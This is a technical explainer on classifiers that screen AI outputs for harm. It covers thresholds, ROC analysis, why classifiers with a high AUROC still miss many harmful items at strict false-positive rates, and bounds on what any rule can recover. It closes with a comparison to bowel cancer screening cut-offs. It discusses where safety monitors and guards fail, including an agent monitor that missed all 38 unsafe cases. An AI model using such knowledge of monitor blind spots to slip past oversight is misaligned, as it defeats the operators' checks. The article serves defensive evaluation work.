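# Missed harmful outputs: what a lower classifier threshold can recover and what it cannot

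## What a missed case is, and what a threshold does

An output classifier is a model that scores an AI system's text or images for harmfulness. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use one to check outputs before they reach the user, and they block or review any output that scores above a set threshold. A missed case is a harmful output that scores below the threshold and gets through. A lower threshold would catch some missed cases, but others score no higher than ordinary harmless outputs, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch much of the harmless material.

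The tools for telling these situations apart are older than AI. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) traces them to electrical engineers who wanted to detect enemy objects on battlefields. Medicine soon adopted them to judge diagnostic tests, where the score may be a protein's concentration in the blood and a missed case is a sick patient with a normal result.

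### From text to score to decision

Developer guidance from Google distinguishes input classifiers, which filter what users send to a model, from output classifiers, which filter what the model generates. A classifier may also read a reply together with the request that led to it. Many of these classifiers are guards, which are language models trained or instructed to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes to produce its next word) instead of the text. Much of the best evidence concerns guards and probes that read requests. The measures explained below apply to both requests and replies, but a detection rate for one is weak evidence of the rate for the other.

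A threshold requires a numeric score, but a guard answers with a word, "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for local language use, therefore scores each item from 0 to 1, using the probability that the guard assigns to that word, its first output token.

To choose the threshold, the operator scores a benign pool, a set of items known to be harmless, and finds the value that only a tolerable share of the scores exceed. With 10,000 harmless items and a tolerance of 1%, 100 items score above the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) gives this threshold as τ = Q₁₋α, the (1 − α) quantile of the pool's scores, where α is the tolerated share. The choice of pool matters a good deal. In that paper, one detector of harmful requests, with thresholds set for a 5% tolerance on a curated set of instructions, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless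 prompts from real users, depending on the language model whose activations it read. Recalibration, which means resetting the threshold on other data without changing the classifier, brought the rate back to about 5%.

Some systems score an item more than once. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, evaluate a reply in batches of tokens while the model is still writing it. Each extra scoring is another chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate per scoring becomes 40% per task if the task offers ten independent occasions for an alarm. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per token, per reply or per conversation.

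### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier sorts them as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Recall, known in medicine as sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The other 400 harmful replies went through and are the misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. One minus this rate is known in medicine as specificity.

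All of these counts assume that the labels are correct. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that one guard's miss rate on a benchmark of English texts fell from 9.5% to 3.1% after its developers corrected the labels. Most of the apparent misses were harmless items mislabeled as harmful, so they were no reason to change the threshold or the classifier.

Each threshold gives one pair of recall and false-positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every threshold produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and scores unrelated to harm have an AUROC of 0.5.

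### Rare harm and the price of a false flag

The table also shows what rarity does. Of the 10,590 flags only 600 are right, about one in eighteen, although the classifier is wrong about just 1% of harmless replies. The general formula, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives it in a study of detectors for AI-generated images, is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where precision is the share of flags that are correct, π is the prevalence (the share of all items that are harmful), TPR is recall and FPR is the false-positive rate. Medicine has known the effect for a long time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the standard example of breast cancer screening: with 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and cancer in 1% of the women tested, only about 7% of those with a positive result have the disease.

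If the operator of the service lowers the threshold until the false-positive rate reaches 10%, false flags rise from 9,990 to 99,900. If recall also rises from 60% to 80%, which would be a good result, the operator catches 200 more harmful replies, with about 450 additional false flags for each one.

Operators who block flagged replies therefore use rates far below 10%, and often below 1%. Anthropic's first system of this type raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which the company considered a drawback worth removing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a rate of 0.05% for the successor over one month of traffic. In the invented service above, 0.05% would mean about 500 false flags in a million replies. While developing the successor, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers at a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, a collection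 of real conversations with chatbots.

What a flag triggers matters as much as how often flags occur. In one version of the system, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, and users noticed nothing because the first flag only led to a closer look. An acceptable false-positive rate therefore depends on the operator and the consequences of a flag, not on the classifier alone.

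### Good ranking, poor recall

A classifier with a high AUROC often still misses many harmful items at low false-positive rates. AUROC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where many operators have to run their classifiers, can contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

Two imaginary classifiers show how a higher AUROC can accompany lower recall at a fixed false-positive rate. In the first, every harmful item scores above 98% of the harmless items and below the remaining 2%. Its AUROC is 0.98, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. In the second, 90% of harmful items score above every harmless item, and the other 10% have the same score distribution as harmless items. Its AUROC is 0.95, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is about 90%. Lowering the first classifier's threshold until the false-positive rate is just over 2% recovers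 every harmful item it missed, while lowering the second's until the rate is 10% raises its recall only from about 90% to 91%.

Real scores usually lie between such extremes. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves, Dowd and colleagues give recall at a false-positive rate p as

ROC(p) = Φ(β₀ + β₁Φ⁻¹(p))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β₀ is the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, measured in standard deviations of the harmful scores, and β₁ is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful scores. When the two standard deviations are equal (β₁ = 1), an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to β₀ = 2.33 and a recall of 50% at a 1% false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a recall of 30% at the same false-positive rate.

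Actual classifiers can do much worse than the bell curves predict. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a classifier that looks for attacks in requests, compares it with its predecessor. The older version had an AUROC of 0.987 on English text, for which the equal-spread formula predicts a recall of about 79% at a 1% false-positive rate, but Meta measured 21.2%. A small group of harmless requests with very high scores is enough to cause such a gap, because it pushes the threshold up but barely lowers the AUROC. The newer version has an AUROC of 0.998 and a recall of 97.5%.

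Other studies show the same pattern. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals for harmful requests. Average AUROCs reached 0.962, but no detector averaged more than 41.6% recall over twelve groups of attacks at a 1% tolerance. Gao reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and so treats the sample as too small to be conclusive, but a monitor with respectable recall would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance.

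The best figures for replies come from *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a guard for finance, medicine and law and compares it with eleven others. The guards read each reply along with the request. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best of the twelve had an average recall of 32.0% on five public benchmarks, so on average it missed more than two thirds of the harmful replies.

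### Recoverable and structural misses

A recoverable miss is a harmful output that a lower threshold would catch at a false-positive rate the operator can accept. A structural miss is one that no acceptable threshold would catch, because its score does not distinguish it from harmless outputs.

The detectors of Tehabsim and colleagues show both misses that a lower threshold can recover and misses that it cannot. One detector caught 11% of a certain group of attacks when its threshold flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when the threshold flagged 7.6%. The missed attacks had scored just below the first threshold, so an operator who can accept a 7.6% false positive rate recovers every one. When the same detector ran on a different language model's activations, its recall on that group stayed near zero at every usable threshold.

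The second result came with an AUROC of 0.918, so these attacks outscored most harmless prompts, but not the top few percent, which are the only ones that matter when the budget is tight. Whether a miss is recoverable or structural therefore depends on the budget. A miss that is structural for a service that blocks at 0.1% may be recoverable for one that sends 10% of its traffic to a second check. On the test set of Choi and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, caught 48.1% of harmful replies at a 1% false-positive rate and 65.1% at 5%. About a third of its misses at 1% are therefore recoverable, but only for an operator who can accept 5%.

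Raising a threshold also creates misses. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes raising the threshold of a Polish-language guard between two versions to reduce false flags. Recall fell by 4 to 15 percentage points on a benchmark of almost entirely crime-related text, and the false-positive rate on real user prompts came to about 0.7%. The AUROC stayed between 95.9% and 98.0%, so the ranking had not deteriorated. Restoring the old threshold would recover the new misses but also bring back the false flags.

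An operator who mistakes a structural miss for a recoverable one lowers the threshold, which annoys users or overloads reviewers and recovers almost nothing. An operator who makes the opposite mistake retrains the classifier when lowering the threshold would have been enough. Retraining can catch far more than a lower threshold does. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the original guard caught 68% of a set of harmful requests at a 10% false-positive rate, while retrained versions caught 88 to 89% at a 1% rate.

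### Structural relative to what

A miss is "structural" if it persists as long as the operator changes only the threshold. The operator may still be able to fix it by changing the scoring function, the internal features it works on, the input the classifier sees, or the written policy that defines what counts as harmful. A change later in this list usually requires changes to earlier items, since a new policy requires new labels and new training. Any of these changes also requires a new threshold.

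The scoring function turns the classifier's input into a number. Training can change this function without changing anything else, which can fix a structural miss but also create others. Meta credits the increase in recall between its two versions mainly to a new training objective, which adds a penalty for overconfident predictions on harmless prompts, whether those predictions are right or wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues used a detector that compares each request with 1,600 reference examples, and replaced 200 of these with examples resembling the group of attacks it missed. With one language model, recall on that group rose from 0.2% to 100% at a newly set 5% threshold, but average recall on the other eleven groups fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With another language model, the swap lowered recall on both the target group and the rest.

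The activations a probe reads also limit what it can detect. If they are alike for a harmful and a harmless text, no training on them will separate the two, and the developer has to use another layer, another model or the text itself. Gao states the general principle that activations computed from an input cannot contain information about its harmfulness that the complete input lacks. Activations can make that information easier for a small classifier to use, which is why probes work, but they can also lose it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) similarly argues that the recorded features used to predict violent crime cap the precision of any classifier built on them.

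A classifier can miss a harmful output because its input lacks the information needed to identify the harm. For example, the same sentence can be a harmless answer to one request and a harmful answer to another. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give it the same score both times, however good its training, so any threshold flags both cases or neither. Including the request removes this obstacle, and Anthropic's classifiers now receive both the request and the response.

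Finally, the policy itself can cause a miss. Choi and colleagues' guard has instructions to judge content against a list of thirteen unsafe categories, from violence to misinformation. If a reply causes harm outside these categories, "safe" is the correct verdict under the instructions, and the more closely a guard follows its list, the lower it will score the reply.

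## How much a lower threshold can recover: the mathematics

Suppose an operator knows only that a classifier catches 53% of harmful items at a 1% false-positive rate. The benefit of a lower threshold depends on where the other 47% score, and two standard models of the scores give very different estimates. Both models apply to scores of requests and of replies.

### Two models of the scores

In both models, the harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold t, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is its cumulative distribution function. A rate of 1% corresponds to t = 2.33 and a rate of 10% to t = 1.28.

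In the first model, the harmful scores follow the same bell curve, shifted upward by μ:

recall(t) = 1 − Φ(t − μ)

This is the equal-spread case of the formula from Dowd and colleagues. In this case, every harmful item carries some signal, and a miss is an item that happened to score low for a harmful item.

The second model comes from radiology. Dorfman and Berbaum (2001), in *Formal contaminated binormal model and fits of the model to classic ROC*, wanted to explain experiments in which readers raised very few false alarms over many normal patients and still missed some of the abnormal ones. They assumed that for a certain proportion of abnormalities the reader picks up no signal at all, so that these cases score exactly like normal ones. If a is the share of harmful items that do carry a signal, then

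recall(t) = a(1 − Φ(t − μ)) + (1 − a)(1 − Φ(t))

The first term counts the items with a signal, which score μ higher on average. The second counts the rest, which pass the threshold only as often as harmless items do. The model is called the "contaminated binormal model" because this second group contaminates the harmful scores with scores from the harmless curve. Dorfman and Berbaum also fitted the model to radiology data that lacked the extreme pattern that had prompted it, and for several studies it fitted better than the conventional models.

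Retraining the classifier may raise a, but moving the threshold leaves a where it was.

### One operating point fits both

In a contaminated model with a = 0.7 and μ = 3, 30% of harmful items carry no signal and the other 70% stand out clearly. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 0.7 × 0.750 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 53%. A single shifted curve with μ = 2.40 has the same recall at that rate, but the two models' recall differs at every lower threshold.

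| False-positive rate | Recall, contaminated model (a = 0.7, μ = 3) | Recall, single shifted curve (μ = 2.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 53% |
| 5% | 65% | 77% |
| 10% | 70% | 87% |
| 20% | 75% | 94% |
| 50% | 85% | 99% |

At 90% recall, the first classifier flags about 67% of harmless items and the second about 13%. Recall at one threshold therefore does not show whether the misses are recoverable. To find out, the operator has to measure recall at several thresholds, as researchers have done for guards on indirectly worded requests.

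The AUROC cannot replace those measurements. For the contaminated model it equals 0.5(1 − a) + aΦ(μ/√2), which is 0.84 in the example. A single shifted curve with the same AUROC would have a recall of only 18% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 53% for the contaminated model, but its recall would be higher at false-positive rates above about 25%. Chakraborty and Svahn (2011) met the same problem in *Estimating the parameters of a model of visual search from ROC data*, when they fitted two different models to data from five real readers. The average areas under the curves differed by less than 1%, but the curves had qualitatively different shapes.

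The price of each extra catch also behaves differently in the two models. *Chapter 7 Proper ROC models*, from an online textbook on radiology, derives a general rule: the slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, meaning the density of harmful scores at that value divided by the density of harmless scores. For the contaminated model the ratio is

(1 − a) + a·exp(μt − μ²/2)

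With the example's values, the slope is 8.7 at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.66 at 10%, and it approaches 1 − a = 0.3 as the threshold keeps falling. In a service where one reply in 1,000 is harmful, each additional catch comes with about 115 false flags near the first threshold, 1,500 near the second and 3,300 near the lowest threshold. For the single shifted curve, the slope falls to zero, but by then few misses remain to be recovered.

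### Chance recovery

Any lower threshold catches some misses, even when the score contains no information about them. To judge a recovery, the operator needs to know how many of those misses an uninformative score would also have caught.

Let the false-positive rate go from f₁ to f₂. Before the change, a share 1 − f₁ of harmless items scored below the threshold. The change flags a further f₂ − f₁ of all harmless items, so the share of previously unflagged harmless items that it newly flags is

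chance recovery = (f₂ − f₁) / (1 − f₁)

If the missed harmful outputs have the same distribution of scores as the unflagged harmless ones, a lower threshold flags the same share of each group. Raising the share of harmless outputs flagged from 1% to 10% then catches 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%, of the misses. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% catches 0.9%.

The observed recovery is (r₂ − r₁)/(1 − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the recalls before and after the threshold is lowered. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% recovers 72% of misses under the single shifted curve and 36% under the contaminated model. Both figures are well above the 9.1% recovered among items with no signal, so the first reduction helps even the contaminated classifier. About 37% of that classifier's misses at the 1% rate have a signal that fell short of the threshold, and the lower threshold recovers 83% of them. It recovers 9.1% of the other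 63%, which carry no signal.

A second threshold reduction, from 10% to 20%, would recover 11% of the remaining misses by chance. It still recovers 55% under the single shifted curve, but only 16% under the contaminated model, where nine in ten of the remaining misses carry no signal. A good result from one reduction is therefore poor evidence that the next will also do well.

Observed recovery equals chance recovery exactly when the ratio (1 − r)/(1 − f), known in medicine as the negative likelihood ratio, is the same at both thresholds. In the contaminated example, the ratio falls from 0.48 at a 1% false-positive rate to 0.33 at 10% and 0.31 at 20%, and levels off at 1 − a = 0.30. Once the ratio stops falling, lowering the threshold further recovers misses only at the chance rate.

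In the test by Choi and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 recovered about a third of the harmful replies it had missed when the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 5%. Chance alone would have recovered 4.0% of them, so most of the gain must have come from real signal. The two measured recalls are not enough to determine how much more a still lower threshold would recover. A contaminated model with a = 0.75 and μ = 2.7 fits both recalls closely, and so does a model with two bell curves in which the harmful scores are about 1.6 times as spread out as the harmless ones. At a 20% false-positive rate, the models predict recalls of 78% and 82% respectively, a difference that a test with a few hundred harmful replies could easily miss.

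Recovery can also fall below chance when the misses score lower than ordinary harmless items. This might happen if the classifier has learned to treat some feature of the misses as a sign of safety.

### Where the misses rank

An operator can run an equivalent check without a second threshold by computing, for each miss, the share of unflagged harmless items that score below it. If the misses score like harmless items, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average 50%. If a lower threshold can recover the misses while flagging few additional harmless items, the shares cluster near 100%.

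The two checks are equivalent because the ranks of the misses among unflagged harmless scores determine how many misses any lower threshold would recover. For example, lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 10% newly flags the top 9.1% of unflagged harmless scores, and it catches exactly the misses that rank within that 9.1%.

In the worked example, a miss from the single shifted curve outranks 92% of the unflagged harmless items on average, and a miss from the contaminated model outranks 67%. Few of the contaminated model's misses rank close to that 67% average. A minority carry a strong signal and cluster near the top, while most carry none and are spread evenly over the whole range. An operator who looks only at the average might conclude that all the misses carry a weak signal. A small reduction in the threshold would catch most of the cluster, and a large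 reduction would add little beyond it.

### What no rule can do with the same information

A more complex rule than a single threshold would not help the contaminated classifier. This follows from a theorem that Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved for statistical tests in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. In its standard form, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, the likelihood-ratio test is a most powerful test among all tests with the same significance level. For a classifier, the significance level is the false-positive rate and power is recall. The best possible rule for a given false-positive rate therefore flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios. An item's likelihood ratio is its probability among harmful items divided by its probability among harmless ones.

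To prove this, let A be the set of items whose ratio is at least k, and let B be any other set with the same false-positive rate. Because the rates are equal, the items only in A and the items only in B contain the same share, h, of all harmless items. The items only in A have ratios of at least k, so their share of all harmful items is at least k·h. The items only in B have ratios below k, so their share is at most k·h. Replacing A with B therefore never raises recall.

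Developers often convert raw scores into probabilities, usually with a formula that preserves the order of the scores. *Chapter 7 Proper ROC models* explains that an increasing transformation of the likelihood ratio leaves the ROC curve unchanged, and the same holds for any score. A conversion that preserves order can make a threshold easier to interpret, but it cannot recover a miss that moving the threshold would not.

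In the contaminated model, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a threshold is the best rule. No other way of using the same score would reduce the 67% false-positive rate at 90% recall.

The ratio does not always rise steadily with the score. If the two bell curves have unequal spreads, it always falls over part of the scale. With β₀ = 0.7 and β₁ = 0.5 in the formula from Dowd and colleagues, the harmful scores are twice as spread out as the harmless ones, and the ratio reaches its minimum about half a standard deviation below the average harmless score. Below that point the ratio rises again, so very low scores also indicate harm, and the best rule flags outputs at both ends of the scale.

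Statisticians who work with radiology data distrust such fits. In *Using the Mean-to-Sigma Ratio as a Measure of the Improperness of Binormal*, Hillis and Berbaum (2011) assume that a meaningful diagnostic score rises with the likelihood of disease, and this model generally violates that assumption. In most radiology data, the two-ended rule is probably an artifact of the bell curves. For an AI classifier, the data are worth checking, because it is quite possible that a group of harmful texts has abnormally low scores. If so, a new mapping of the old score would recover some misses without retraining.

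The lemma applies separately to each kind of information a rule may receive, whether the score, the activations behind it or the text. A measure called the total variation distance puts a limit on each. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Any rule, however complicated, flags some set of inputs. Its recall is the probability of that set among harmful items and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set among harmless items, so

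recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the harmful and the harmless distributions of whatever the rule reads. For the contaminated score, TV = a(2Φ(μ/2) − 1), or 0.61 in the example. Whatever an operator does with that score, the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to at least 39%.

The bound is most useful for showing that a target is impossible. In the example, it shows that 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of at least 29%, though the rate actually needed is 67%. At strict thresholds, the bound can be almost useless. The hypothetical classifier that ranks every harmful item just below the top 2% of harmless ones has a TV of 0.98 but catches no harmful items at a 1% false-positive rate.

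A similar limit applies to the AUROC. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), a study of detectors that separate machine-written from human text, gives the AUROC of the best possible detector as

½ + TV − TV²/2

This is the area under the highest curve that the bound permits, which starts at a recall of TV and rises one-for-one with the false-positive rate until recall reaches 1. Some pairs of distributions do not allow this curve, so the expression is an upper limit. For the contaminated score the limit is 0.92, but the best possible use of the score achieves 0.84.

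The study's main argument is that two sources become easier to tell apart when many samples from each are judged together. If the distributions of single samples are a small distance δ apart, then the distributions of n independent samples are at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2) apart. With δ = 0.1, this guarantees nothing for 100 samples but a distance of about 0.987 for 1,000. An operator who can judge many outputs from the same account together may therefore detect what no threshold on a single output could. The gain depends on the samples being independent and coming from the same distribution. An account that asks for one harmful reply among hundreds of harmless ones satisfies neither condition very well.

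In practice, nobody knows the total variation distance between harmful and harmless texts. A classifier's measured recall minus its false-positive rate is a lower bound on this distance, apart from sampling error, but the distance can be large even when the classifier is poor. An operator can show that a miss is structural for a given score by looking at the scores, but needs a separate argument to show that the text itself lacks the information needed to tell that it is harmful.

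### Cases with no score at all

In both models every item has a score, so a low enough threshold flags everything. In the radiological search model, which Chakraborty developed for readers who search images for lesions, an item may have no score. The reader first notices suspicious places and then rates each one. The image gets the highest of these ratings, or no rating if the reader notices nothing.

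*Chapter 7 ROC predictions of the RSM* derives how far such a reader can go. Let λ be the average number of harmless places per image that attract the reader's attention, with a Poisson distribution, and let ν be the probability that the reader notices any given lesion. An image without lesions has no suspicious places with probability e^(−λ). An image with L lesions has none with probability e^(−λ)(1 − ν)^L, assuming that the reader notices each place independently. Even if the reader reports every suspicious place, however weak the suspicion, the rates stop at

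highest false-positive rate = 1 − e^(−λ)

highest recall = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 − ν)^L

With λ = 0.1, ν = 0.7 and one lesion per diseased image, the curve ends at a false-positive rate of 9.5% and a recall of 73%. The other 27% of diseased images have no rating, so lowering the threshold cannot recover them. The reader can increase recall further only by flagging unrated images at random, which follows a straight line from the end of the curve to the corner where the reader flags everything. The slope of that line is (1 − ν)^L, which is 0.3 here. The contaminated model approaches the same slope when a = 0.7, so in both models the last misses can be recovered only at the chance rate.

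*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a study of CT scans of the colon in which radiologists gave no confidence score to patients in whom they detected no abnormality. The study's statistician entered a zero for each of these patients so that the analysis could include every patient. An ROC curve drawn from such data continues smoothly to the upper right corner, even though the zeros do not rank the patients who received them.

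The upper right of the curve often has no data points for human readers, and researchers disagree about how the curve should be drawn there. *On the Shape of the Population ROC Curve* attributes the gap to occult abnormalities, which are present but leave no visible trace. In its simulated detection tasks, human observers' curves near that corner bent upward, ran straight or bent downward, depending on how often such hidden signals occurred. So a smooth curve fitted to results at strict thresholds is weak evidence about what a very low threshold would achieve.

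AI screening can impose the same limit on recall without any human reader. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, the second classifier scores only the exchanges that the first passes on. If, for illustration, the first passes on 80% of harmful exchanges, recall cannot exceed 80% even with the second threshold set to zero. If lowering the second threshold stops improving recall, the operator should check the first stage before concluding that the second classifier needs retraining.

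### What a guarantee on the miss rate promises

Some statistical methods let an operator choose a miss rate in advance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, present one that works with any existing model and makes no assumption about the shape of its scores. For a harmfulness classifier, the operator collects n harmful items with scores and picks a tolerated miss rate α. The method then selects the highest threshold at which

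(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 harmful calibration items and α = 10%, the threshold may miss at most 99 of them rather than 100, because the method counts the next harmful item as a miss to be safe. This guarantees that the probability of missing the next harmful item is at most α, averaged over random draws of the calibration items and the new item.

The proof requires two conditions. First, the old and new items must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds if they all come independently from one source, and fails if users change their wording after the operator sets the threshold. Second, the loss must never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. Misses satisfy this condition because lowering the threshold never adds a miss.

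Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with the share of missed polyp pixels as the loss and a limit of 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images and checked the result on 781 others, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, within the limit as the theorem requires, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

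False positives appear nowhere in the guarantee. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the method falls back on its most cautious setting, which for a classifier means flagging everything. This happens automatically with too few examples: for α = 1%, the operator needs at least 99 harmful items before any other result is possible. With plenty of examples and a contaminated score, the outcome is nearly as bad. Once the threshold is low enough to catch practically all items with a signal, the required false-positive rate is approximately

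1 − α / (1 − a)

For a = 0.7, a miss rate of 10% requires flagging 67% of harmless items, 5% requires 83%, and 1% requires 97%. For the single shifted curve with μ = 2.40, the same miss rates require flagging 13%, 23% and 47%. The guarantee holds in all six cases.

This excess comes from the classifier, not the calibration method. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, with independent items and continuous scores, the actual miss rate is at least α − 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 examples and α = 10%, it lies between 9.8% and 10%, so the procedure flags hardly more than its target requires. If calibration flags two thirds of the benign pool, the operator knows that the score cannot achieve the chosen miss rate without roughly that many false positives.

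Including false flags in the loss, the obvious remedy, breaks the second condition, because a lower threshold then reduces one part of the loss and increases the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one. Since the lowest threshold flags everything, the new loss counts every harmless item as a false flag at every threshold, and the resulting guarantee is of little use here.

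*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) later relaxes the condition. It separates the original proof into two steps and shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that one additional data point should barely affect the result. A loss that always falls as caution increases is one way to ensure stability, but there may be others. But the total variation bound holds for any choice of loss. With the contaminated score, no threshold can keep misses to at most 10% and false positives to at most 1%, because the two rates always add up to at least 39%.

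The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of harmful items in the calibration set. If one kind makes up 8% of the set and the classifier catches nearly everything else, a threshold can miss that kind completely and still satisfy a 10% limit. An operator who cares about a particular kind of harm needs to calibrate for it separately, using enough examples of that kind.

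## Cancer screening: misses below the cut-off and misses without a signal

Bowel cancer screening provides real data in place of the assumed figures in the worked examples. Every participant has a numeric score, the programmes keep the scores of people who tested negative, and cancer registries later record which of those people had cancer.

The faecal immunochemical test measures haemoglobin, a blood protein, in a stool sample. Bowel tumours often bleed, so a high reading is a warning sign. If the reading reaches a cut-off, given in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool (µg/g), the programme offers a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Everyone else waits for the next test, usually two years later. Countries choose very different cut-offs, mainly because their capacity for colonoscopies differs. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by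 cutoffs* (Ola, Seum and colleagues, 2026) lists programmes with cut-offs from 8.5 µg/g in Flanders to 120 µg/g in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a negative test and before the next test is due. Screening programmes count interval cancers to estimate how many cancers the test misses.

### A low cut-off: Flanders

*Optimizing the colorectal cancer screening programme using faecal immunochemical test (FIT)* (Tran, Peeters and colleagues, 2022) covers screening in Flanders between 2013 and 2018, when the cut-off was 15 µg/g. Screening detected 10,122 cancers among participants, and another 1,534 were interval cancers. In every group by sex, age, tumour location and stage, 83 to 92% of the patients with interval cancers had a reading of 10 µg/g or less. Lowering the cut-off from 15 to 10 would therefore have caught only 8 to 17% of the missed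 cancers in each group.

The expected gain was similarly small in an American programme. According to figures that Tran and colleagues cite, lowering the cut-off from 20 to 10 µg/g would raise sensitivity from 76.3% to 79.3%, and the number of positive tests per detected cancer from 52 to 85. Those ratios are averages over all detected cancers, but each additional cancer detected at the lower cut-off would come with roughly 900 extra positive tests.

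Many of the missed tumours probably bled too little for the test to detect. The odds of a cancer being an interval cancer rather than a screen-detected one were 3.5 times as high in the right side of the colon as in the left. Right-sided tumours are more often flat, with fewer blood vessels near the surface. Their blood also has further to travel, so more of the haemoglobin may break down on the way. In one group of screened patients, haemoglobin levels were 12.4 µg/g for right-sided cancers and 60.0 µg/g for left-sided ones.

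The test also limits how low the cut-off can go. Tran and colleagues considered readings between 3 and 10 µg/g too unreliable to support a cut-off in that range. Flanders has since adopted a cut-off of 8.5 µg/g, but with another manufacturer's test. Different tests give different numbers, so the Flemish cut-off is not directly comparable with Tran and colleagues' figures.

### High cut-offs: Scotland, the Netherlands and Stockholm

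Scotland's cut-off is 80 µg/g. Clark, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Interval cancers in a national colorectal screening programme*, found 801 screen-detected and 548 interval cancers in the programme's first year, so the test missed 41% of the cancers. They calculated that 19.7% of the same cancers would have fallen below a cut-off of 10 µg/g, which means that about half of the interval cancers had readings between 10 and 80 µg/g.

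Relatively few of the interval cancers were just below the cut-off. About 9% had readings between 60 and 80, and 22% between 40 and 80. The Scottish figures also include the share of all participants who test positive at each cut-off, so one can calculate chance recovery and the increase in positive tests from each further reduction.

| Change in cut-off (µg/g) | Remaining interval cancers recovered | Chance recovery | Extra positive tests per extra cancer |
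|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 | 22% | 2.1% | about 100 |
| 40 to 20 | 24% | 3.2% | about 170 |
| 20 to 10 | 19% | 4.5% | about 400 |

The first step recovers over ten times as many cancers as expected by chance, and the last only about four times as many. The recovery rate alone doesn't show this decline, because each step recovers about a fifth of the cancers still missed. For comparison, the programme has about 23 positive tests per detected cancer at its current cut-off.

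The calculation assumes that everyone above the new cut-off has a colonoscopy and that the colonoscopy finds the cancer. Another Scottish estimate, which Tran and colleagues cite, is less favourable. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 40 would reduce the interval share only from 50.8% to 45.9%, about a tenth, and would require 58.6% more colonoscopies. The recoverable share can therefore differ considerably between two groups of patients even at the same cut-off.

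In Lothian, the area around Edinburgh, 121 of 257 interval cancers had readings between 10 and 79 µg/g, as Gerrard, Garau and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers*. They estimate that a cut-off of 30 would reduce missed cancers by 28% and require about 48 more colonoscopies a week in a region of some 916,000 people. The cancers that a lower cut-off could catch were no less serious than the others, since about 54% of those with readings between 10 and 79 were at an advanced stage when diagnosed, compared with 53% of those below 10 and 38% of screen-detected cancers.

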